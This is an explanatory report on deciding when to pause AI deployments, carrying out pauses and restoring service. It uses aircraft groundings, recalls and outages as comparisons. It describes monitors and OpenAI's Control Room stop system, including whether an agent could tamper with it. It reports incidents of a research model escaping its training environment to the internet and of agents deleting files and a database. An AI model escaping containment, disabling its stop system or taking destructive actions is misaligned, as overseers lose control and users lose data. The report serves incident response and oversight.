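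Supporters of a broad pause argue that the company can undo a pause but not an injury. They also point out that narrowing a pause takes evidence, some of which will come from new injuries if suspect systems stay in service. Supporters of a narrow pause reply that broad pauses mostly hurt people the fault would never have affected. Even a long list of suspects may leave out the real cause, in which case the pause protects nobody. Each unnecessary pause may also make people slower to obey the next one.

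On the duty officer's estimates, both positions cost more than following the break-even rule.

| Policy | Deployments paused | Pause cost ($ thousand an hour) | Expected harm from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The two failing agents | 18.0 | 26.6 | 44.6 |
| Break-even rule | The failing agents and the summariser | 28.0 | 6.9 | 34.9 |
| Broad | All except internal search | 56.0 | 0.02 | 56.0 |

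But these figures depend on the officer's list of suspects. Aircraft groundings and product recalls show what can happen when the list is incomplete or wrong. Many of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often each kind of stop succeeds.

### Returning to service without a cause

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, immediately stopped its Comet passenger services, although the government had not withdrawn the aircraft's certificate. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), a committee looking for any possible cause considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty flying controls, fatigue in the wing, weak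 windows and engine fire, and thought fire the most likely.

Engineers modified the fleet to address these possibilities. The board that advised the minister on air safety acknowledged that the cause was still unknown and might also explain an earlier crash near Calcutta. It still recommended a return to service because it believed the engineers had done everything humanly possible. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, at a similar stage of its climb, and 21 people died.

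The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains what the committee had missed. Repeated pressurisation was wearing out the metal at the corners of the cabin's squarish windows. The manufacturer had trusted the cabin because a test section had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles. But the manufacturer had earlier tested the same section at twice the normal pressure, which had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. A cabin from the working fleet failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, and the two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900. An AI team could make a similar mistake if it tested a copy of a deployment with different settings from the live one.

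BOAC's first grounding covered the right aircraft, but it ended when the engineers ran out of ideas. Searchers were still raising the wreckage off Elba that later provided the decisive evidence, and they recovered far more than officials had expected in March. Little of the Naples aircraft could be recovered, so the court could give no positive answer about that crash, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955). Comets did not carry airline passengers again for four years, and by then the aircraft was a new model.

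Boeing's 787 also returned to service before anyone knew exactly what had gone wrong, but with a different kind of fix. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, and the FAA announced a review but let the aircraft keep flying. On 16 January, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s that day, and the FAA grounded the six US aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) describes the cause as "currently under investigation" and gives no estimate of the cost.

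Even without a known cause, the two failures were strong evidence that Boeing had underestimated the risk. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent hot gas or fluid about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such failures in that time would have been at most about one in 74,000.

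The FAA allowed flights to resume in April, after Boeing redesigned the battery installation. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure that vented outside the aircraft. These changes would limit the damage from an overheating cell, whatever caused the overheating. Investigators concluded that a short circuit inside a cell started the Boston fire, but they never determined what caused the short circuit.

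In January 2014, a cell overheated in a battery of the new design on a 787 parked at Narita airport in Japan. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that the other seven cells still worked and that nothing outside the enclosure was damaged. The bureau could not isolate the cause of this overheating either.

The Dreamliner grounding lasted more than three months, and The Japan Times (2014) described it as the longest that US regulators had imposed on a large airliner since the 1950s. DW's *FAA clears Dreamliner fix* (2013) puts the cost of refitting United Airlines' six aircraft at $2.8 million, excluding the cost of lost flights.

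The Comet's engineers tried to remove every cause they could imagine, whereas Boeing also limited the damage an overheating battery could do. When the cause is unknown, it is safer to limit the damage as well. The health-care company could let the payments agent prepare payments but have an accountant check and send each one, which would limit the losses whether the fault was in model M1, platform P2 or the new connector. Replacing only the connector would probably leave the fault in place.

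### Acting on a possible link

The dispute over grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was about how strong the evidence of a shared cause had to be. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both crashed within minutes of take-off. Some 40 countries barred the aircraft before the United States did, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. Canada acted a few hours before the United States, based on satellite tracking that showed possible but unproven similarities between the two flights.

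The FAA announced on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, then reversed its decision the next day (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). It had received new evidence from the wreckage and better tracking data, but it still lacked proof. Its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), refers only to "the possibility of a shared cause". The order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights but not take off again.

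The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the planes sooner because the accidents looked similar. According to The Independent, one engineer's draft analysis suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed. The FAA never completed or reviewed the analysis because it lacked detailed flight data.

Officials had some grounds for waiting. Wallace, reporting on the same investigation for CNN, notes that competing data suggested the crashes did not involve the same system. Sawt Beirut International reports that FAA officials were also frustrated that foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft before they had data linking the accidents.

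The draft estimate of a 25% chance of another crash over 60 days implies a chance of roughly 1.4% over the three days between the second crash and the grounding. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people, so the expected death toll from waiting was between two and three. The true figure was probably lower, since other countries had already grounded many of the aircraft. An immediate grounding would have stopped flights for three more days, and the FAA could have lifted it if the data had shown no link.

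Investigators eventually traced both crashes to a safety feature that malfunctioned and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. 2LT reports that the grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Officials can order a stop in an afternoon, but ending it may take far longer. This is a poor argument against acting early, because most of the time and money went on dealing with a real defect.

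The decision after the first crash was harder. A House of Representatives committee, which by then knew about the second crash, wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" by leaving the aircraft in service, Good Morning America reported. Boeing and regulators had assumed that pilots would recognise and override a malfunction within a few seconds, according to Fortune (2020). An AI company that relies on staff to catch a suspect deployment's mistakes makes a similar assumption, and should test it before leaving the deployment running.

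The inspector general concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its own procedures, which left much to engineers' judgement. One recommendation in HSToday's summary is that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet. An AI company could likewise write down how similar two failures must be before it pauses other deployments that share a component.

### Following a part or a software version

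Regulators can stop fewer aircraft when they know which ones have the suspect part. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9. The next day the FAA grounded every 737-9 with that panel design, according to the US Department of Transportation, but not the rest of the 737 MAX family. Nobody yet knew why the panel had come off. The NTSB later found that it had been missing the bolts meant to hold it in place.

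The 737-9 grounding covered 171 aircraft. On 24 January the FAA approved an inspection that each had to pass before flying again. By 5 February, about 95% of the 737-9s in the United States had passed, according to FlightGlobal. The grounding applied to every aircraft in a narrow group, and airlines could return them to service one at a time because inspectors had something specific to check.

A grounding can also extend to another model with a similar design. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing came off during take-off. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s within days on Boeing's advice, and the FAA then prohibited flights until the aircraft had passed an inspection. The FAA soon extended the order to the DC-10, an older aircraft with a similar pylon. Later that month, investigators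 reported fatigue cracks in the parts holding the pylon to the wing. The MD-11 made up about 9% of UPS's fleet, and the company later retired the type.

The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025 is the closest case to an AI rollback. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched downwards, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a particular software version. On 28 November, Airbus and the European regulator told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before they flew again. For most, this meant reinstalling an earlier software version, which took a few hours. Three days later, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

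That speed was possible because Airbus had already identified a suspected cause and airlines knew which software each aircraft ran. Identifying that cause had taken Airbus about four weeks, during which the affected A320s kept flying. Regulators grounded the MD-11 much sooner after its accident, when they knew less about the cause but knew that an engine had come off.

### Blaming the wrong food

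Grounding every aircraft of the type that failed will take the faulty ones out of service even if nobody has identified the fault. Food warnings can more easily miss the cause because they often depend on a theory about which food is making people ill.

In spring 2008, people across the United States fell ill with the same uncommon strain of *Salmonella*. Interviews suggested that patients were more likely than healthy people to have eaten raw tomatoes. In early June, the FDA warned consumers in New Mexico and Texas about certain kinds of tomato, then extended the warning nationwide. But people kept falling ill, and the FDA could not trace the suspect tomatoes to a common source. In July, investigators found the strain on a jalapeño pepper at a Texas distributor, and later on a serrano pepper and in irrigation water at a Mexican farm. More than 1,400 people had confirmed infections. Tomato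 growers estimated their losses at over $100 million.

Tomatoes and jalapeños are both common in salsa, so many patients had eaten both. Similarly, the health-care company can't yet distinguish between its three suspects because both failing agents use all of them. Studying groups of people who had fallen ill after eating at the same restaurant helped investigators distinguish between the two foods, because recipes showed what was in each dish. They never entirely ruled out that tomatoes were a source early in the outbreak.

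Germany had a deadlier outbreak in 2011, caused by a rare strain of *E. coli*. On 25 May, federal health authorities advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce, particularly from northern Germany. The next day, officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers after tests found *E. coli* on some of them. By 31 May, further tests had shown that the strain on the cucumbers was not the one infecting patients. On 10 June, authorities identified sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony as the source. A smaller outbreak in France later helped European investigators trace both outbreaks to the same batch of fenugreek seeds imported from Egypt.

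More than 50 people died. Demand for Spanish vegetables collapsed, and the European Union set aside €210 million to compensate growers across Europe. The Hamburg warning was narrow and the federal one much broader, but neither included sprouts, the food that was making people ill.

The cucumbers really were contaminated, which made the mistake easier to make. An AI team that examines a suspect component closely may likewise find a real bug that did not cause the incident. The team should check whether the bug would produce the errors people have seen.

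The company has reason to pause the two failing agents whatever the cause, but it is pausing the summariser only because it suspects M1. If internal search began to fail in the same way, the officer would have to reconsider the whole list, since search uses none of the three suspects. Food investigators are slow to learn that a warning named the wrong food, because weeks can pass between a meal and a confirmed case. An AI company can often learn of a similar mistake within hours, if someone is checking the outputs of the deployments it left running.

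These cases show clearly that a mistaken warning can hurt producers, but they are weaker evidence that it makes people ignore the next one. Ten years after the tomato mistake, US authorities warned against all romaine lettuce, and shops and restaurants quickly removed it. False alarms could have a different effect inside a company, where the same few managers would remember every one.

### Starting broad, and starting narrow

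On 20 November 2018, two days before Thanksgiving, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told Americans not to eat any romaine and businesses not to sell it. By then, investigators had linked 32 illnesses in 11 states to an outbreak of *E. coli*. They suspected romaine but did not know where the contaminated lettuce had grown. Even if they had known, most shoppers could not have used the information, because packages did not usually show the growing region.

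Six days later, the FDA narrowed the warning to lettuce from the Central Coast regions of northern and central California. Producers agreed to label romaine with where and when they had harvested it, so shops could sell lettuce from elsewhere. Investigators later found the outbreak strain in a reservoir on a farm in Santa Barbara County, though lettuce from that farm could not have caused every case. The outbreak made 62 people ill. The broad warning made businesses throw away a lot of safe lettuce, but most people can do without romaine for a week.

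Patients cannot so easily do without heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots during dialysis and surgery. In January 2008, the manufacturer Baxter recalled nine lots after dialysis patients had severe allergic reactions. Patients then reacted to other lots, but the FDA feared that a full recall would cause a dangerous shortage because Baxter supplied about half of the heparin used in the United States. In February, Baxter stopped making the type of vial involved, and the FDA let hospitals use existing stock with precautions. At the end of the month, once another manufacturer could meet the demand, Baxter recalled almost all of its remaining heparin products.

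In March the FDA identified a contaminant in raw material from China. The substance resembled heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests. Other companies also recalled products after testing for the contaminant. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths after allergic reactions or sudden drops in blood pressure, but could not establish how many the contaminant had caused.

The first recall was too narrow because lot numbers identified batches of the finished drug, and the contamination had entered earlier, in material that went into many batches. But a full recall in January might have killed people too. The FDA's decision resembles the one about the note summariser, which could hurt patients whether it is left on or turned off. In such cases, finding a replacement may do more to make a broad stop possible than learning more about the fault.

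### Records that make narrowing possible

Investigators could narrow these stops only when records or labels separated the suspect items from the rest. AI deployments need similar records.

| Record in the cases | What it allowed | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft's parts | Grounding only the 737-9s with one panel design | An inventory of the components and permissions of each deployment |
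| Software version on each aircraft | Returning A320s to an earlier version | The exact versions of the model, instructions, connector and configuration behind each output |
| Lettuce's harvest region and date | Selling romaine from unaffected regions | The time of each request and the group of servers that handled it |
| Batches of seeds or raw drug material | Finding a source shared by different products | Suppliers' records of what their own services depend on |

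The second and third rows require a log entry for every output and a list of what each deployment is supposed to use. Suppose M1's supplier is gradually introducing a new build of the model under the same name. The log shows that all the bad outputs from the two failing agents came from the new build, which has handled 10% of the summariser's requests. If the build is at fault, the summariser's harm rate is $5,000 an hour instead of $50,000. That is less than the $10,000 an hour it costs to pause, so doctors could keep their summaries while the company asked the supplier to send its requests to the old build.

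Without the log, the officer would know only that all three deployments use M1. In 2008, packers often sorted tomatoes from different growers into the same boxes by size and ripeness, which made the tomatoes harder to trace. A model name that always points to the latest version creates a similar problem, because it can refer to different versions over time. Companies can avoid this by choosing a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and by recording which version answered each request.

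Only suppliers will have some of the information. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic's customers could not have seen that some of their requests were going to the wrong servers. A contract could require a supplier to attach an identifier to each answer and, during an incident, to explain which servers and software the identifier refers to. The company should also keep the log somewhere that does not depend on the deployments it describes, since a faulty connector could corrupt or lose its own records.

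### How AI deployments differ from aircraft

A grounded aircraft cannot crash, and airlines can usually offer passengers another flight. The health-care company's summariser is more like heparin, because withdrawing it may harm patients. The strong case for grounding aircraft on weak evidence therefore does not apply to every AI deployment.

Engineers can often stop and restore software within minutes. This favours a broad first pause, since the company could quickly resume whatever it cleared. But even a short pause can cost more than the harm it prevents. Pausing customer chat for 15 minutes would cost about $5,750, including $4,000 for stopping and restarting it, and would prevent only about $500 of expected harm.

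Aircraft of one type are also much more alike than most AI deployments are. Two 787s had the same batteries and did the same job, so a failure in one was good evidence about the other. A failure in the summariser is weaker evidence about the payments agent, because they share a model but use it for different work.

A company with 50 nearly identical coding agents is in a position more like an aviation regulator's. If two of them began deleting files, the company should pause all 50 and restart each one after checking it, because the other 48 probably have the same weakness and most software changes can wait. If the agents instead summarised clinical records and two began to fail, the evidence about the other 48 would be just as strong, but the company would need enough staff to read the records before it paused them all.

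## Carrying out the pauses and restoring service

The health-care company's team is ready to pause the coding agent, then the payments agent, then the clinical note summariser. Before each pause, it should ask whether a milder measure would remove the harm. The team then has to cut off the deployment, save its logs, confirm that the deployment has stopped and watch where its work goes. It needs to restore service just as carefully, because a restart can also cause an outage.

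### Measures milder than a pause

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the ways a developer can restrict a model already in use into five kinds.

| Kind of measure | Their example | A version for the health-care company |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular users or groups | Offer summaries only in some clinics |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of outputs per hour | Halve the number of payments |
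| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs | Remove the coding agent's write access |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Block chat's answers about medicines |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market | Switch off everything that uses M1 |

They illustrate these measures with an invented case. A developer lets customers send more requests per hour, which makes it practical to build agents on its model. Journalists then discover that these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The developer brings back the old limit but exempts customers it has already listed as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It contacts safety-critical customers who are not on the list to discuss a fallback, and lifts the limit several months later. The health-care company could also draw up its exemptions in advance, starting with the clinics that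 would struggle most without summaries. These measures work only if the developer controls access to the model, so they are of little use once people have downloaded a copy.

Developers have since added controls on individual sessions and actions, which matter more now that models act as agents. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent through a long session and pauses the session if the agent seems to be getting around a restriction. The user can resume it if the alarm was false, though a user in a hurry might also dismiss a real alarm. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to review each action before it happens, deny unauthorised ones and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to approve. A developer can also send blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic did when it restored Claude Fable 5.

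The duty officer can compare measures by adding the hourly cost of each one to the harm it would fail to prevent. The figures for the payments agent, which is certainly faulty, might be as follows.

| Measure | Cost of the measure ($ thousand an hour) | Harm that gets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Half the usual number of payments | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| Full pause | 15 | 0 | 15 |
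| Accountants approve payments above $20,000 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Accountants approve every payment | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Limiting the number of payments works badly because the agent still gets the same share of them wrong. Having accountants approve every payment is the cheapest option if they catch 95% of the errors, and it remains cheaper than a full pause if they catch more than about 78%. They need to see the original invoices, not copies that arrive through the suspect connector. Organising these checks takes time, so the team should block payments first and introduce approval afterwards.

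A milder measure also depends on the team knowing what kind of harm to expect. Requiring approval for payments would not stop the agent from emailing suppliers false information. The team should therefore withdraw every permission the agent doesn't need to prepare payments.

### Cutting off access before saving the logs

Investigators will need the agent's instructions, its recent requests and actions, its memory, its queue of unfinished tasks and the version of every component it used. Some faults disappear when conditions change, as Anthropic's compiler bug did, so the saved records may be the only evidence of what happened.

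But saving the records first can be expensive. If the team spent ten minutes copying logs before starting any of the three pauses, the delay would cost about $10,300. The team should normally revoke the agent's access, then copy the records, leaving the server running in isolation until that is done. The exception is a system that deletes its working files when a session ends. The team should find out beforehand which systems do this and have them send their logs elsewhere as they run.

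The team should also check what else depends on anything it switches off. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI made a faulty code change to a cluster (a group of computers managed together) that mainly handled low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the work for customers, according to *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (OpenAI, 2025). Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had more errors for about 35 minutes, before a rollback restored normal service. If the coding agent and the warehouse router shared a credential, revoking it would stop the router too, which would cost $20,000 an hour.

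### Knight Capital's rollback

Rolling back a system without understanding the fault can make the fault worse. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the company (2013) describes what its staff did.

Knight had updated its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges, for a new trading programme. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on. When orders carrying the flag arrived that morning, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much of a customer's order had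 been filled, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept buying and selling.

Staff searched for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also contained the old function, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the servers began to malfunction like the eighth. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

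Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have stopped new trades even if nobody knew which server was at fault.

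OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 went much better. The company finished releasing an update on 25 April, and users found that the model flattered and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

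OpenAI could undo the whole update without knowing which part was to blame. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but the company suspected they had done harm together. Undoing all of them was reasonable because the previous version had recently served the same users in the same conditions. At Knight, removing the new code did not restore the old conditions because orders still arrived with the flag.

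If the health-care company wants to return to its old tool connector, the team should first try the rollback on an isolated copy, with the agents' access still cut off. The officer estimates only a 0.20 probability that the new connector is the cause, so the rollback would probably not fix the malfunction. The old connector might also misread data if other software has already begun sending it in the new connector's format.

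### When the automatic stop fails

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet from a training environment that should have kept it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert sounded about 12 minutes later and a staff member acknowledged it within three minutes. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

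The monitoring worked, but an acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen an alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours longer than it should have. Responders should therefore treat an automatic stop as unconfirmed until someone has checked it, and should have a manual method ready.

The best check uses records that the paused deployment does not produce. For the payments agent, the bank can confirm whether it is still receiving payments from it. If the agent normally makes 100 payments an hour, it would make about eight in five minutes, so five minutes without any is strong evidence that it has stopped. A gap in activity is much weaker evidence for an agent that acts rarely. If the coding agent changes a file about once every half an hour, it would make no changes in 85% of five-minute periods even while running. An engineer should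 therefore try to use the coding agent's revoked credentials and confirm that the systems refuse them.

If the deployment is still acting after a set time, such as five minutes, the team should move to a cruder control without waiting for an explanation. It might block the agent's network traffic, then ask the hosting company to shut down the agent's server. Stan reports experts' warning that large models run across many data centres, set up so that losing one doesn't stop the model. They also warn that the model's developer may not control all of those centres. The health-care company would need its suppliers to confirm that they have stopped every copy.

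The company should also practise pausing its agents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to promote a shutdown switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. A monthly test on a copy of each agent would show whether the automatic stop works and how long the manual one takes. The results would also make the stop times used to set the pause order more accurate.

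### OpenAI's Control Room

In November OpenAI described how Control Room, the system behind its 35-second halts, stops research tasks by refusing them permission to use a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models examine another model's reasoning and actions and, depending on the risk, either raise an alert or pause the task. To pause a task, the monitoring system sends the task's ID to Control Room. When the task next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the task still has permission and, if not, refuses the request.

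A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions and may rely on one that is out of date. In that time, Claude Code could have deleted about 16,000 files at the alleged rate of 466 a second. The PocketOS agent deleted a whole database in nine seconds. OpenAI is trying to make stops immediate, but backups and narrow permissions would still be needed because refusing new output might not end what an agent had already started, such as a program that deletes old files.

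Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until it is working again. An agent therefore can't keep running by disabling the system that would stop it. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all research on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. The 35-second limit does not apply to the models that customers use, which run on separate, more centralised systems. OpenAI says it already has ways to withdraw a deployment and handle emergencies on those systems.

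### Agents that respond to their own incidents

A faster approach is to build the response into the agent. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested this with rules written mostly in ordinary language. Each rule names the tool that triggers a check, describes the incident to look for and lists the actions to take. In one example, an agent that runs a program checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, checks for other exposed files and ends the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

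Xiao and colleagues tested the system on three types of agent: those that write code, act in a physical or simulated environment, or operate a computer. It detected more than 90% of incidents, and its rates of successful repair and of preventing a repeat were both above 95%. These are good results for a system that responds without a human. But if the repair rate applies only to detected incidents, up to about one incident in seven could still go undetected or unrepaired.

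The method is less suitable when the cause is unknown, because the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. If M1 is faulty, the payments agent may misjudge its own payments or make the problem worse while correcting it. The rules also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated, and the agent checks for them only after it has acted. The method could help with familiar mistakes, such as exposed files, but the company would still need a way to stop the agent without relying on it.

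### Where the work goes

Once the summariser has stopped, doctors might use internal search to look up patients' drugs, and a wrong result could injure a patient. The $1,000 an hour harm rate for internal search would then be much too low. Doctors might instead paste notes into a public chatbot, and the company could lose control of confidential records.

When it pauses the summariser, the team should tell staff what to use instead. It should also watch the number of searches, the phone queue and how often other software retries failed requests. If searches doubled in the first half hour, the officer would have to re-estimate the harm rate for search and might have to restrict what doctors can use search for.

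### Restarting without another outage

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how a restart can delay recovery. It began in Service Control, the software that checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorised and within customers' limits. Google's incident report (2025) explains that code the company added on 29 May contained an error that appeared only when the software read a certain kind of policy. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

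Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions then started to recover, but in some larger ones, including us-central1 in Iowa, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed to read. The software did not make them wait random, increasing intervals before retrying. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some of the load to other databases, so full recovery in Iowa took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

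A backlog can create a similar surge in an AI deployment. Suppose the payments agent normally makes 100 payments an hour, and staff have handled half of the 400 that fell due during a four-hour pause. If the agent resumed with the fault still present and immediately paid the other 200, it would make about four wrong payments and lose the company $80,000 within minutes. Releasing 20 at a time would give the accountants a chance to notice an error before all 200 were paid.

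After the outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks down. OpenAI's Control Room does the opposite and fails closed, blocking them. A company can use the break-even probability to choose between the two for each deployment. On an ordinary day, each of the six deployments has about a 1% chance of having a fault, far below even the coding agent's break-even probability of 10%. If the authorisation system merely lost power, stopping them all would therefore do more harm than good. But if the coding agent might have caused the breakdown by tampering with the system, the probability that it is faulty could easily exceed 10%, so that agent should fail closed. The router should fail open, because it is worth running even when faulty.

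### The order in which OpenAI resumed work

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed the paused workloads one by one. Some research restarted under the new controls, while other work needed further changes. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

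The September pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI would resume only after it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now takes place in an environment with no internet connection.

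OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet and instead planned a fresh run with additional alignment work. Similarly, if an agent's memory or files may contain the fault, a company could rebuild the agent from a trusted version. Starting again costs more, but the company doesn't have to prove that nothing harmful remains.

The health-care company can use Smith's rule again to decide which deployment to check first. This time it should divide the hourly cost of keeping each one paused by the time needed to check it.

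| Deployment | Pause cost ($ thousand an hour) | Time to check (hours) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Clinical note summariser | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The coding agent, which the team stopped first, comes back last. It was dangerous to leave running but is cheap to do without.

### Resuming while the cause is unknown

A company can sometimes resume service without a diagnosis, either by replacing suspect components to make the fault less likely or by limiting the harm the fault could do, as Boeing did with the 787's battery enclosure. Suppose doctors agreed to check every drug and allergy in a summary against the patient's record, and this halved the summariser's harm rate to $25,000 an hour. Its break-even probability would double to 0.40, just above the 0.39 chance that it has the fault. That margin is too small to rely on, but a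 modest amount of reassuring evidence would make it reasonable to resume.

The payments agent could return in stages. Suppose engineers move it to platform P1 with the old connector but have to keep M1, so there is still a 0.39 chance that the agent has the fault. At first, accountants approve every payment, which costs $6,000 an hour. On the figures above, this is worthwhile until the probability of a fault falls below about 0.16. If one payment in 50 goes wrong with the fault and two in 1,000 without it, the probability reaches that level after 68 payments without an error, or about 40 minutes. Continuing to 150 error-free payments would lower it to 0.04 and add less than an hour of checking.

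The company should decide before the trial how many errors would make it stop again. Otherwise, staff who are eager to resume may explain away each error as it appears. Over 150 payments, two possible limits would work as follows.

| Limit | Chance of stopping a healthy agent | Chance of stopping a faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 26% | 95% |
| Two errors | 4% | 80% |

A limit of one error suits the payments agent because stopping a healthy agent costs about $12,000 for the stop and restart, plus the cost of the extra time paused, while a faulty agent that passed the trial would lose $40,000 an hour. The company might prefer a limit of two for a deployment that is expensive to interrupt and does little harm.

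When nobody can check outputs before they take effect, the company can limit the harm by starting with a small share of the work, but this provides less evidence. If the summariser returned in one clinic with 10% of the usual requests, it would produce only two summaries an hour. A fault that spoiled 1% of summaries would then have an 85% chance of causing no errors in the first eight hours. The company should test the summariser on old notes before it returns, and should not expand the trial just because a day has passed without a known error.

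The people or tools checking the outputs should not depend on the suspect components. A monitor that runs on M1 could miss M1's mistakes, and one that receives its data through the new connector might never get the data that would reveal them. Accountants with the original invoices and doctors with the full records are slower but more independent. They should keep checking a sample after the deployment has returned to full service, because an old fault may appear only under an unusual load or after a rare request. Condon reported that in September OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.
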